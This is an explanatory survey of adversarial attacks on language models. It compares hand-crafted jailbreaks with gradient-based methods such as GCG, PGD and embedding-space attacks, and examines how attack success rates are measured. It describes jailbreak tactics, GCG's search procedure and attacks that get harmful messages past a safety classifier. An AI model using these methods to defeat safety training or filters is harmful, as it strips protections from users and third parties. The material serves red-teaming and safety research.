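# Why hand-crafted attacks often beat gradient-optimized attacks on language models

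## The attacks being compared and how success is measured

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input built to make the model fail. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recalls that methods that followed a classifier's gradient used little compute and broke published defenses more reliably than any person could. Researchers later applied the same approach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with much less success. Automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of tuning, and are "routinely outperformed by expert humans" who work by trial and error.

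This is unusual only by the standards of machine learning. Nasr and colleagues point out that elsewhere in computer security, people find most new attacks and use software as an aid. Algorithms working alone beat people mainly when an attack reduces to a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Attacking an image classifier is that kind of problem, but so far attacking a language model mostly isn't.

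### Why images are easier to attack

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change any of them by any small amount. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the classifier's error grows as that pixel brightens. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient for the altered image, and repeats. A limit on the total change keeps the picture looking the same to a person. A typical limit, given in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range.

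Little of this carries over to language models. Harm can't be computed with a formula the way a classifier's error can, so attackers optimize a stand-in, usually the probability that the answer opens with a phrase of agreement. Text is also made of whole words, which can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. Nor is there an equivalent of the limit on pixel changes. That limit exists because swapping a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog would prove nothing about a classifier, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many models under one set of rules, draws the same contrast between image attackers, who alter an existing input and have to preserve its meaning, and attackers of language models, who may write anything from scratch.

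Rando and colleagues conclude that optimizing over discrete text is close to random search, and that the best attacks now often come from human experts. Theirs is a position paper, and its claim about experts depends on the quality of other people's experiments.

### Tokens, refusal and access

A language model reads text as tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding, then uses arithmetic on these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. A gradient with respect to the embeddings therefore exists, just as it does for pixels, and it indicates which way to move each vector. But the vocabulary's embeddings are isolated points in the space of possible vectors, so a change almost always ends between them, at a vector that no text produces.

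Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, often using human ratings of the models' answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. But developers also train these models to do what users ask, and Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Don't Listen To Me* that attackers exploit the conflict between these two aims.

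A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training taught it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from the user's task. The user is then the victim and may end up with leaked data or deleted files.

What an attacker can try depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

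- With white-box access the attacker holds the model's weights, can read its internal states and can compute gradients.
- With access to output scores the attacker sends prompts and receives the model's scores for possible next tokens, but no gradients.
- With text-only access, the position of an ordinary chatbot user, only the generated answer comes back.

Someone who has the model's weights can also do everything an ordinary user can, which makes it more puzzling that people typing into a chat window are beating methods with strictly more information about the target. An attacker without the weights can still use gradients by optimizing a prompt on open models and hoping that it transfers to the target. The transfer attack in HarmBench optimizes a single suffix against four open models at once.

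### The families of attack

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Uses gradients | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space attack | The embedding vectors themselves | Yes | Vectors that need not match any text | Weights |
| Continuous relaxation | A weighted mixture of tokens at each position | Yes | Real tokens, after a conversion | Weights |
| Gradient-guided token search | Real tokens | Yes, to shortlist replacements | Real tokens, usually gibberish | Weights |
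| LLM-driven attack | The whole prompt, through another language model | No | Ordinary text | Text only |
| Hand-crafted attack | The whole prompt, through a person | No | Ordinary text | Text only |

Of the attacks on language models, an embedding-space attack is the most similar to an image attack. The attacker changes the embeddings directly, as one would change pixels, in whatever direction the gradient points. Only someone who runs the model can do this, because a chat window accepts text, not vectors.

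Continuous relaxation lets each position in the prompt hold a mixture of tokens, say 60% of one and 40% of another. Gradient descent can optimize these mixtures because they vary smoothly, but the attacker must eventually convert them into real tokens. The strength that an attack loses in this conversion is called the discretization gap. GBDA works this way, using a smooth approximation to picking one token. PEZ, a related method, optimizes continuous vectors and snaps them to the nearest real tokens as it goes. Together with embedding-space attacks, these methods make up the family of continuous optimization.

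Gradient-guided token search uses real tokens at every step. The best-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacements for the tokens of a suffix, then tests the candidates on the model. This takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues cite 256,000 queries to optimize a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each), and Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-center GPU for each prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters.

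The remaining attacks use ordinary text. PAIR has an attacker model write a prompt and revise it based on the target's reply. TAP does the same along a branching tree of variants. PAP has a model reword the request using a list of persuasion strategies. In a hand-crafted attack, a person writes the prompt.

Researchers often call GCG a "discrete" attack because it searches over real tokens instead of arbitrary vectors. GCG also uses gradients, so "discrete" does not mean "hand-crafted" or "not gradient-based". A result in which discrete attacks beat continuous ones would therefore not settle whether hand-crafted attacks beat gradient-optimized ones.

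GCG's output differs measurably from ordinary text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a string, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) reports it for successful attacks on three small open models. PAIR's prompts averaged between 9 and 10, while GCG's averaged between about 2,300 and 4,300.

Some attacks don't fit neatly into the table. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. Best-of-N repeatedly sends the same request with random changes to its characters, using neither gradients nor rhetoric. Nasr and colleagues describe all attacks, including human ones, as a single loop: propose prompts, score the results, select the promising ones, update, and repeat. On that view, the families differ mostly in who or what proposes the prompts. A person or a language model proposes whole ideas, while GCG proposes a changed token.

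### What people write

A hand-crafted attack is either a reusable template, into which anyone can paste a request, or a live conversation. Templates are much better documented because hobbyists post them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts, while GCG adjusts only 20 tokens. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

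Yu and colleagues read 448 such prompts and sorted them into five categories with ten patterns. Two coders using the same scheme agreed closely. Several patterns rely on persona or fiction, asking the model to play a character with given traits or to act out an imagined situation in which the request belongs. Others claim authority, for instance by having the model simulate a version of itself with higher privileges, which Shen and colleagues call privilege escalation. A related group disguises the purpose of the request by presenting it as research or a joke. Others change the language or format, so that the model answers in translation, in program code, or by continuing a text that has already begun. Yu's fifth category consists of combinations of the other four. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families, including persuasion, encoding, and prompts that overload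 the model's attention. Its taxonomy draws partly on attacks from a red-teaming challenge (an organized attempt to make a system misbehave).

Attack prompts usually seem to combine several tactics. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* mined chat logs from users who had not been asked to attack a model, kept 16,854 harmful prompts that had got past a lightly safety-trained model, and had GPT-4 label the tactics in each. This produced about 105,000 instances of tactics, which fell into about 5,700 clusters. A prompt from the logs contained 6.3 tactics on average, against 4.6 for PAIR, 4.7 for TAP and 3.9 for PAP. These numbers are rough, because a language model counted the tactics and the clusters depend on a similarity threshold, but people seem to combine more tactics in one prompt than attacker models did in 2024.

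These collections consist of single prompts, so they hardly capture gradual escalation, where a person begins with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden one over several turns, adjusting to each reply. Rando and colleagues list multi-turn conversation, persona and social engineering among the qualities that are hard to optimize automatically. Writing working jailbreaks is not a rare skill, since even people with no experience of language models managed it in Yu and colleagues' study of 92 participants.

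Templates also become less effective as models are updated, while a person can adapt their prompts. The best prompts in Shen's collection succeeded 95% of the time on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then available. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts fell below a 10% success rate. Rewording a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% back to 86%. The "human jailbreaks" entry in HarmBench is a fixed set of templates from the wild, so it measures how well old text works on a given model, not what a person could do by working on that model for an afternoon.

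### Attack success rate

Nearly all the comparisons use one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases in which a judge finds that the attack worked. For a harmful behavior $y$, an attack method $g$ and a target model $f$, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The method $g$ supplies the prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The target's answer to each, cut off after $T$ tokens, is $f_T(x_i)$. The judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The experimenter chooses the judge, the cutoff and the way of counting attempts, and any of these choices can greatly change the measured success of the same attack.

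Mazeika and colleagues found that changing even the length cutoff $T$ alone could shift ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a simple search for refusal phrases. Success rates fell as answers got longer, presumably because a longer answer leaves more room for a refusal phrase to appear. Earlier papers used different cutoffs, so their success rates could hardly be compared. HarmBench fixes the cutoff at 512 tokens.

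The choice of judge distorts measured success more. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran GCG on 520 harmful requests against two open models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and gave the same 1,040 answers to eight judges from the literature. Measured success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. A human annotator, one of the researchers, put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference well within noise. But one judge made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. Another made Llama 3 look twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successes. The results also depend on the cutoff for success. On one five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only the top score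 gave 1.3%.

Some of this disagreement comes from error and some from different definitions of success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the behavior as a success even if the resulting code would not run, because it aims to test the model's safety, not its competence. Wan's annotator accepted that standard for weapons and hacking but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

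Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that four judges from the literature agreed with human labels on attack-produced answers only slightly more often than chance. Mazeika and colleagues measured 93% agreement for their own classifier, but the samples differ. Schwinn's labelers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But flagged answers are the ones an ASR counts as successes, and the labelers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful.

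How much this distorts a result depends on how often the attack truly works. If that true rate is $\alpha$, then on average

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this to show that two equally safe models can receive different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. Weak attacks suffer most. Suppose an attack works 4% of the time and the judge catches every success but also miscounts 3% of the failures: the measured rate is then nearly 7%.

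Judges' errors don't always favor the same family of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense suffixes provoke more confused answers, which judges mistake for compliance. That would inflate GCG's measured success rate. The original evaluations of PAIR and TAP used the same judge to steer the attack and to score it, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that this lets an attack overfit to the judge's mistakes.

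Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on one try, it succeeds at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. In a published comparison on Llama 2, a method that only varies the settings for sampling answers scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the 0.89 effectively counted a request as a success if any of 392 answers succeeded, while GCG's score used one answer per request. With 392 independent tries, a prompt with $p = 0.01$ succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also took 160 plain requests from another study, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each from the smallest Llama 2 at a very random setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods that the original study tested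 on that model. Many of the requests were harmless (one asked for tips on dating apps), which inflates both figures, but plain repetition is clearly a serious baseline.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a successful one. Best-of-N may try a request 10,000 times. In one of Schwinn's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for these false positives.

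Attempts are hard to count consistently when one of the attackers is a person. GCG tests a quarter of a million candidates on its own copy of the model and then submits one prompt to the judge. A person in a live conversation can try repeatedly, and the study may record only whether any attempt worked. A forum template gets a single try, but it comes from a long search by hundreds of strangers, and Yu and colleagues dropped the prompts that forum users had voted down. These budgets can't be converted into one another. Comparisons within a single study, with one judge and a stated budget, are more reliable than comparisons across papers, and wide gaps are more reliable than narrow ones. Wan's eight judges disagreed about which Llama was safer under GCG, but all eight scored GCG at least 58 percentage points below a white-box attack that disables refusal inside the model.

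## How gradient-based attacks search for a prompt

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, precisely defined the proxy for harm that attackers optimize. The proxy is the probability that the model begins its answer with one particular sentence of agreement. Most later attacks use the same objective.

Call the whole prompt $x$ and the tokens of the chosen opening $t_1,\dots,t_H$. The attacker looks for a prompt with a low loss, where

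$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H\mid x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the opening, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely. It is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Because the attacker supplies the target tokens, the model can score all of them in one pass without generating anything. This takes much less compute than generating a full answer and sending it to a judge.

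Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the model's answer because any request has many acceptable answers, and forcing one exact answer would be too strict and useless for other requests. They expected that a model whose answer begins with agreement would go on to comply. The opening also has to restate the request. If the target were only a first word of agreement, the search could find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would agree to something harmless.

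The loss can fall even when the attack fails. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that open with the target sentence and then refuse, and others in which the model names a dangerous function but writes a safe version of it.

In the standard setup, the attacker chooses 20 tokens to follow the request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20}=10^{100}$ possible suffixes. Changing one token at a time reduces the options to 2 million swaps per step (20 positions times 100,000 tokens). But measuring the effect of each swap takes a full pass through the model, so testing every swap would take 2 million passes per step. GCG measures only 512 swaps per step, and its whole run uses 256,000 evaluations, about an eighth of the number needed to test every swap in a single step.

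### How GCG chooses a swap

GCG uses the gradient to guess which 512 swaps are worth testing. A model can represent the token at each position as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where that token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives that token's embedding. The gradient with respect to the list has one number for every token in the vocabulary, including those not currently in the prompt.

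Xu and colleagues spell out what these numbers mean. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the embedding now at some position and $\mathbf{b}$ the embedding of a candidate token. To a first approximation,

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{b})\approx\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{a})+(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{a})$$

The right-hand side takes the slope of the loss at the current token and extends it in a straight line to the candidate. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 2 million swaps at once. A step of GCG then runs as follows:

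1. Compute the gradient at the current suffix, which at the start is just filler.
2. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the lowest predicted loss. That leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random from this shortlist, each of which changes one token.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss and return to the first step.

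The method adopts the best of the 512 candidates even when it is worse than the suffix it replaces, so the loss can go up for a while. The tokens must also stay the same when they are converted to text and back, but a tokenizer may split the text differently. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents software for comparing such attacks, and its version of GCG discards candidates whose tokens change.

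GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps, then chooses among them with the forward passes in step 4. An older method, HotFlip, skips that step and takes the swap that the gradient ranks first. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers, and HotFlip finished last by a statistically significant margin. Another predecessor, AutoPrompt, tests its candidates, but only at one position per iteration, chosen in advance. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

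That small change made a large difference. Zou and colleagues ran four methods for 500 steps with 20 adjustable tokens against Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In one test the model had to output an exact harmful string, and in the other it only had to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | Request, Vicuna | Request, Llama 2 |
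|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 |

GCG outperforms AutoPrompt by the most when the target is an exact string, because the optimizer has to control every token of the output. On ordinary requests to Vicuna, which resists very little, the two perform about equally well. GBDA and PEZ, the two continuous relaxation methods in the test, hardly worked at all, and for a while this seemed to show that continuous relaxation was ineffective in general.

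The same procedure can produce one suffix for many requests. Zou and colleagues added up the gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On Llama 2, the resulting suffix succeeded on 84% of requests that the search had never seen, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Adding up losses over several open models as well produced suffixes that transferred to closed ones. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the researchers reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. In some runs, transfer got worse toward the end of the 500 steps even though the loss on the open models was still falling.

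In a small experiment in the same paper, one of the researchers took the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5 after 256,000 evaluations and had 30 seconds for each to reword the readable part of the prompt. Nearly all of them then worked. The optimized suffix apparently stayed in place, so the result doesn't show what rewording could do alone.

### Changing the embeddings directly

An attacker who runs the model can skip tokens altogether. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append extra vectors after the embeddings of the request and adjust them by signed gradient descent:

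$$\mathbf{e}^{(s+1)}=\mathbf{e}^{(s)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{e}}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

Each step moves every coordinate of every added vector by the same amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The researchers tried five kinds of gradient descent and found this one the most stable. Unlike image attackers, they set no limit on how far a vector could move. They did not change the request's own embeddings because doing so risked overfitting and garbled answers.

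A token of Llama 2 has an embedding of 4,096 numbers. An attacker who adds a vector directly can adjust all 4,096 smoothly and at once, which is a large advantage over choosing one of 32,000 tokens. Schwinn and colleagues attacked each request separately and counted it as broken if any answer produced during the attack was harmful. Their success rate was 100% on all four open models, except for 99.4% on Vicuna when they added only one vector.

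The way success was measured inflated that result in two ways. An answer counted as harmful if a search found no refusal phrases in it, and each request had many chances to succeed. In one setting, the success rate was 68.5% when only the first answer that began with the target sentence was judged, and 100% when all the answers produced during the optimization were counted. Even 68.5% is high for an attack that needs orders of magnitude less computation than GCG.

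To produce a prompt that someone could type, the attacker has to convert the optimized vectors into tokens. The simplest method replaces each vector with the nearest real token. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to embedding-space attacks in the style of Schwinn and colleagues and tested the resulting text on 200 requests. It worked on 5% or 6% of them on Llama 2, depending on how harmful an answer had to be, and on 14% or 19% on Vicuna. Some of the drop from nearly 100% comes from the two papers' use of different judges, and the stricter judge also gave GCG only 10% to 13.5% on Llama 2. Schwinn and colleagues also didn't design their attack for conversion. Still, most of its strength clearly depended on vectors that no text produces.

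### A model with two tokens

A toy example shows why rounding is so destructive. Suppose a model has only two tokens, with embeddings $-1$ and $+1$, and the attacker's loss is $\mathcal{L}(e)=e^2$.

From any starting point, gradient descent on the embedding converges to the true minimum at $e=0$, where the loss is 0. But there is no token at 0. The two real tokens are equally far away, and rounding to either gives a loss of 1. The discretization gap is the difference between these two losses. A longer run or a better step size wouldn't close it, because it would only bring the embedding closer to 0.

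The gradient also misleads a method that stays on real tokens. Start at $-1$, where the loss is 1 and the slope is $-2$. The other token is 2 units away, so the straight-line estimate for its loss is

$$1+(-2)\times 2=-3$$

The actual loss there is still 1, and a loss of $-3$ is impossible because $e^2$ is never negative. The slope at $-1$ correctly indicates that a small move to the right would lower the loss, but no small move is available.

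Adding a third token at $0.2$ makes the problem worse. Its actual loss is $0.04$, by far the lowest of the three, but its linear estimate from $-1$ is $1-2\times1.2=-1.4$, which is higher than the estimate of $-3$ for the useless token at $+1$. In one dimension, the linear estimate is always lowest for the farthest token in the downhill direction, even if that token is well past the minimum. HotFlip would therefore choose the token at $+1$. GCG would choose the token at $0.2$ as long as it was shortlisted and then randomly sampled, because GCG measures the true loss before choosing.

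The example can't show how often any of this happens, because real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and the loss is far more irregular than a parabola. It does show that the two methods fail for different reasons. Continuous methods optimize well but lose the result when they convert the optimized vectors to tokens. Token search avoids this conversion, but it uses the slope at the current token to predict the loss at other tokens, which are too far away for the slope to be a reliable guide.

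### Relaxations that aim for real tokens

Continuous relaxation tries to close the discretization gap during the optimization instead of after it. It replaces the single 1 in each position's list with several weights that add up to 1, so each position holds a mixture of tokens. This doesn't close the gap by itself. In the toy model, an equal mixture of the two original tokens sits at 0 and has a loss of 0, just like the vector that descent found earlier, which matches no token. Relaxation methods differ in how they discourage such mixtures.

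GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimizes a probability distribution over prompts. It stores a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for each token $j$ at each position $i$, which for 20 positions and 100,000 tokens means 2 million parameters. Drawing an actual token is a jump that gradients can't pass through, so GBDA draws a smooth approximation to one:

$$\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\Theta_{ik}+g_{ik})/T\big)}$$

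The $g_{ij}$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the token with the largest $\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij}$ a random draw from the distribution that the scores define. The temperature $T$ controls how $\pi$ spreads its weight across tokens, from nearly all on one token at low $T$ to almost even at high $T$. After the optimization, the attacker draws real strings from the optimized distribution and keeps a good one.

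*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) points to a weakness in this scheme. A low temperature makes each sample resemble a real token, but nothing pushes the underlying distribution to settle on one. GBDA can therefore finish with probability still spread over many tokens, in which case the tokens it finally draws depend largely on chance.

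PEZ rounds inside the loop. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced it for finding and tuning prompts in general, and attackers borrowed it. *Prompt recovery*, meaning the search for a text that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture, is another use, and *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) gives a clear account of the procedure. PEZ keeps a continuous prompt $\xi$ in memory. At each step it rounds $\xi$ to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at the rounded prompt, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one:

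$$\xi_{s+1}=\xi_s-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(\xi_s)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ is the rounding. Small steps can add up in $\xi$ until it crosses the midpoint between two tokens, and then the real prompt changes. Every loss that PEZ measures belongs to an actual string, so rounding at the end does not change the loss. The drawback is that PEZ measures the slope at the rounded prompt but applies it to $\xi$. In the two-token model, $\xi$ starts near $-1$, where the slope is $-2$, and moves right until it passes 0. Then it rounds to $+1$, where the slope is $+2$, and moves left again. This repeats forever with a measured loss of 1. That is the best available result with two tokens, but the same behavior would make it hard for PEZ to settle on a prompt in a larger vocabulary.

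Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. PGD takes a gradient step and then projects the result back to the nearest permitted point. For images, the permitted points are those within the limit on pixel changes. For prompts, Geisler and colleagues used two projections.

The first, the simplex projection, restores valid mixtures. After a gradient step, some weights at a position may be negative, or the weights may no longer add up to 1. The projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Tokens with little weight therefore drop out, which already brings the mixture closer to a real token.

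The second projection limits how mixed a position may be. It uses the Gini index,

$$S(p)=1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

which is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even split between two. If a mixture exceeds the current limit, the method pushes it away from the even mixture of its remaining tokens. In the two-token model, a limit of 0.18 permits nothing more mixed than 90% of one token and 10% of the other. That mixture sits at 0.8 or $-0.8$ and has a loss of 0.64. Rounding it adds 0.36 to the loss, where rounding the half-and-half mixture added 1. The attack looks less successful while it runs, but its loss is a much better guide to what the real tokens will do.

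After each update, Geisler and colleagues also test a real prompt. They take the token with the largest weight at each position, compute the loss of the resulting string, and save the string if its loss is the lowest so far. If the search stalls, it restarts from the saved string. PGD's output is the best real prompt found during the search, which may be far from the final mixture. A further relaxation lets the suffix grow or shrink by giving each position a weight between 0 and 1 in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.

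GCG, a discrete attack, and PGD, a continuous one, both compute a gradient over every token at every position, and both measure the loss of real strings before keeping one. GCG uses the gradient to list candidate replacements and then changes one token, while PGD takes a gradient step at all positions at once and then converts the result to a string.

### Whether relaxation works

In early 2024, relaxation attacks had a poor record, and GCG was the leading attack. Geisler and colleagues reported that, after 60 seconds on Vicuna 7B, the attack success rate was 87% for their PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. PGD ran 28 steps per second and GCG ran 0.3, so GCG had completed fewer than 20 of its usual 500 steps by then.

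The comparison favors PGD in several ways. The researchers ran it on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them. They tuned its settings on Vicuna with 50 of the 100 benchmark prompts. They counted successes by searching for refusal phrases, which was probably lenient, since it gave GBDA a 40% success rate even though GBDA barely raised the probability of the target sentence. A 4-point lead is not meaningful under these conditions. It matters more that PGD came close to GCG at all, since earlier relaxations had failed almost completely against the same kind of model.

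Most of the improvement over GBDA came from the choice of relaxation. Adding the variable length and the Gini limit lowered the average loss on Vicuna only from 0.092 to 0.078. PGD narrowed the gap between mixtures and real prompts, but Geisler and colleagues noted that it sometimes needed many iterations to find a better real prompt. They concluded that effective real prompts are much harder to find than effective mixtures.

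In later comparisons, PGD did as well as GCG or somewhat worse. Jacob Chacko and colleagues found that it succeeded less often than GCG on all five models they tested when they applied the stricter of their two standards for harm. PGD's success rate was 7% on Llama 2, compared with 10% for GCG, and 19% on Falcon, compared with 45.5%. They were mainly testing their own relaxation, which adds a penalty for moving away from the average token embedding, around which most real tokens cluster. It succeeded 31.5% of the time on Llama 2, about three times GCG's rate.

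That lead didn't carry over to another task. *Claudini* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 33 published optimizers had the same compute budget and the same job. Each had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output 10 randomly chosen ones. There was no harmful request and no refusal to overcome, and the researchers removed any component that an optimizer used specifically for jailbreaking. Averaged over five models, the losses were:

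| Optimizer | Family | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token search | 4.43 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 11.21 |
| Jacob Chacko and colleagues' method | Relaxation | 16.48 |

ADC, a method from 2024, starts with dense mixtures and gradually makes them sparser. The three leading methods in the table are nearly tied. If the losses in the table are averages per token, as their size suggests, GBDA and PEZ did about as well as guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 11.5. The relaxations therefore differ from each other much more than the best of them differs from GCG. Many benchmarks use GBDA or PEZ to represent continuous optimization, but a poor result for either is weak evidence about the family as a whole.

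Random targets test only optimization, so a method that ranks low on them isn't necessarily a bad jailbreak. Because the suffix is longer than the target, an easy solution is to put the target in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Anyone writing the prompt by hand would try this first, but none of the published optimizers can deduce it from the task. The researchers also had AI agents write new optimizers, and one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noticed within eight attempts that it could start the search from the target itself. On the model Qwen 2.5, this shortcut reached a loss of 0.04, against 7.62 for GCG. The researchers reasonably excluded it from the main comparison because they wanted better optimizers.

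### What later optimizers changed

Some of GCG's successors changed how it picks candidates. MAC averages the gradient over successive steps, so one misleading gradient has less effect. PAL tests fewer candidates per step and samples them slightly differently. GCG's score combines how far a token swap moves with how closely it follows the direction that the gradient predicts will reduce the loss, so a long move in a mediocre direction can outscore a shorter one in a good direction. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens that best match the predicted direction and only then considers distance.

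Ben-Tov and Sharif tested many of these optimizers on actual jailbreak targets. They gave 14 methods the same compute limit against four recent open models, with 15 harmful requests and three random starts each, and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, followed by MAC at 3.5 and GCG at 4.5, and only PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant. GBDA and PEZ trailed again. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5, close to GCG. The comparison didn't include PGD, so it doesn't show how well the better relaxations work on jailbreaks.

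The agents in *Claudini* improved on all of these methods at forcing a model to output randomly chosen tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, working from a library of the 33 published methods and their results, wrote a new optimizer, ran it, read the scores and tried again, about 100 times. Its best versions, which build on a continuous relaxation called ADC, reached an average loss of 1.85. They mostly recombine known parts and tune the settings. The new parts are mainly ways to resume progress when it stalls, such as changing some tokens at random. Without the library, the agent's best loss on Qwen 2.5 was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

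The strongest general optimizer in that test is therefore a relaxation, which would have seemed unlikely in 2023. But on Llama 2, the two best versions scored 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than plain GCG at 4.15 (lower is better). Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, the agents' best attack was instead a variant of token search. It got 80% of harmful messages past the filter, compared with 48% for the best published optimizer.

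The optimizers developed on random tokens also produced working prompt injections. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-70B to ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes, but the best optimizers succeeded against it every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best tuned version of an older method. However, the attacker only needed the model to output one specific word, or one specific label in the case of the safety filter, so producing the target string achieved the whole objective. In a jailbreak, the target string is only the opening sentence of the response, and the attacker wants the text that follows it.

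Several groups have therefore worked on the objective. Xu and colleagues split it into two stages. The first rewards the compliant opening and penalizes refusals that might follow it. Once the opening appears, the second penalizes the model's current harmless continuation, which pushes the search toward a different one. They report 100% success on Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG and 10% and 4% for the LLM-driven attacks PAIR and TAP. I-GCG, another successor to GCG that varies the target sentence, also scored 100%. Better optimizers can beat LLM-driven attacks by a wide margin, at least on this old model and when they have its weights.

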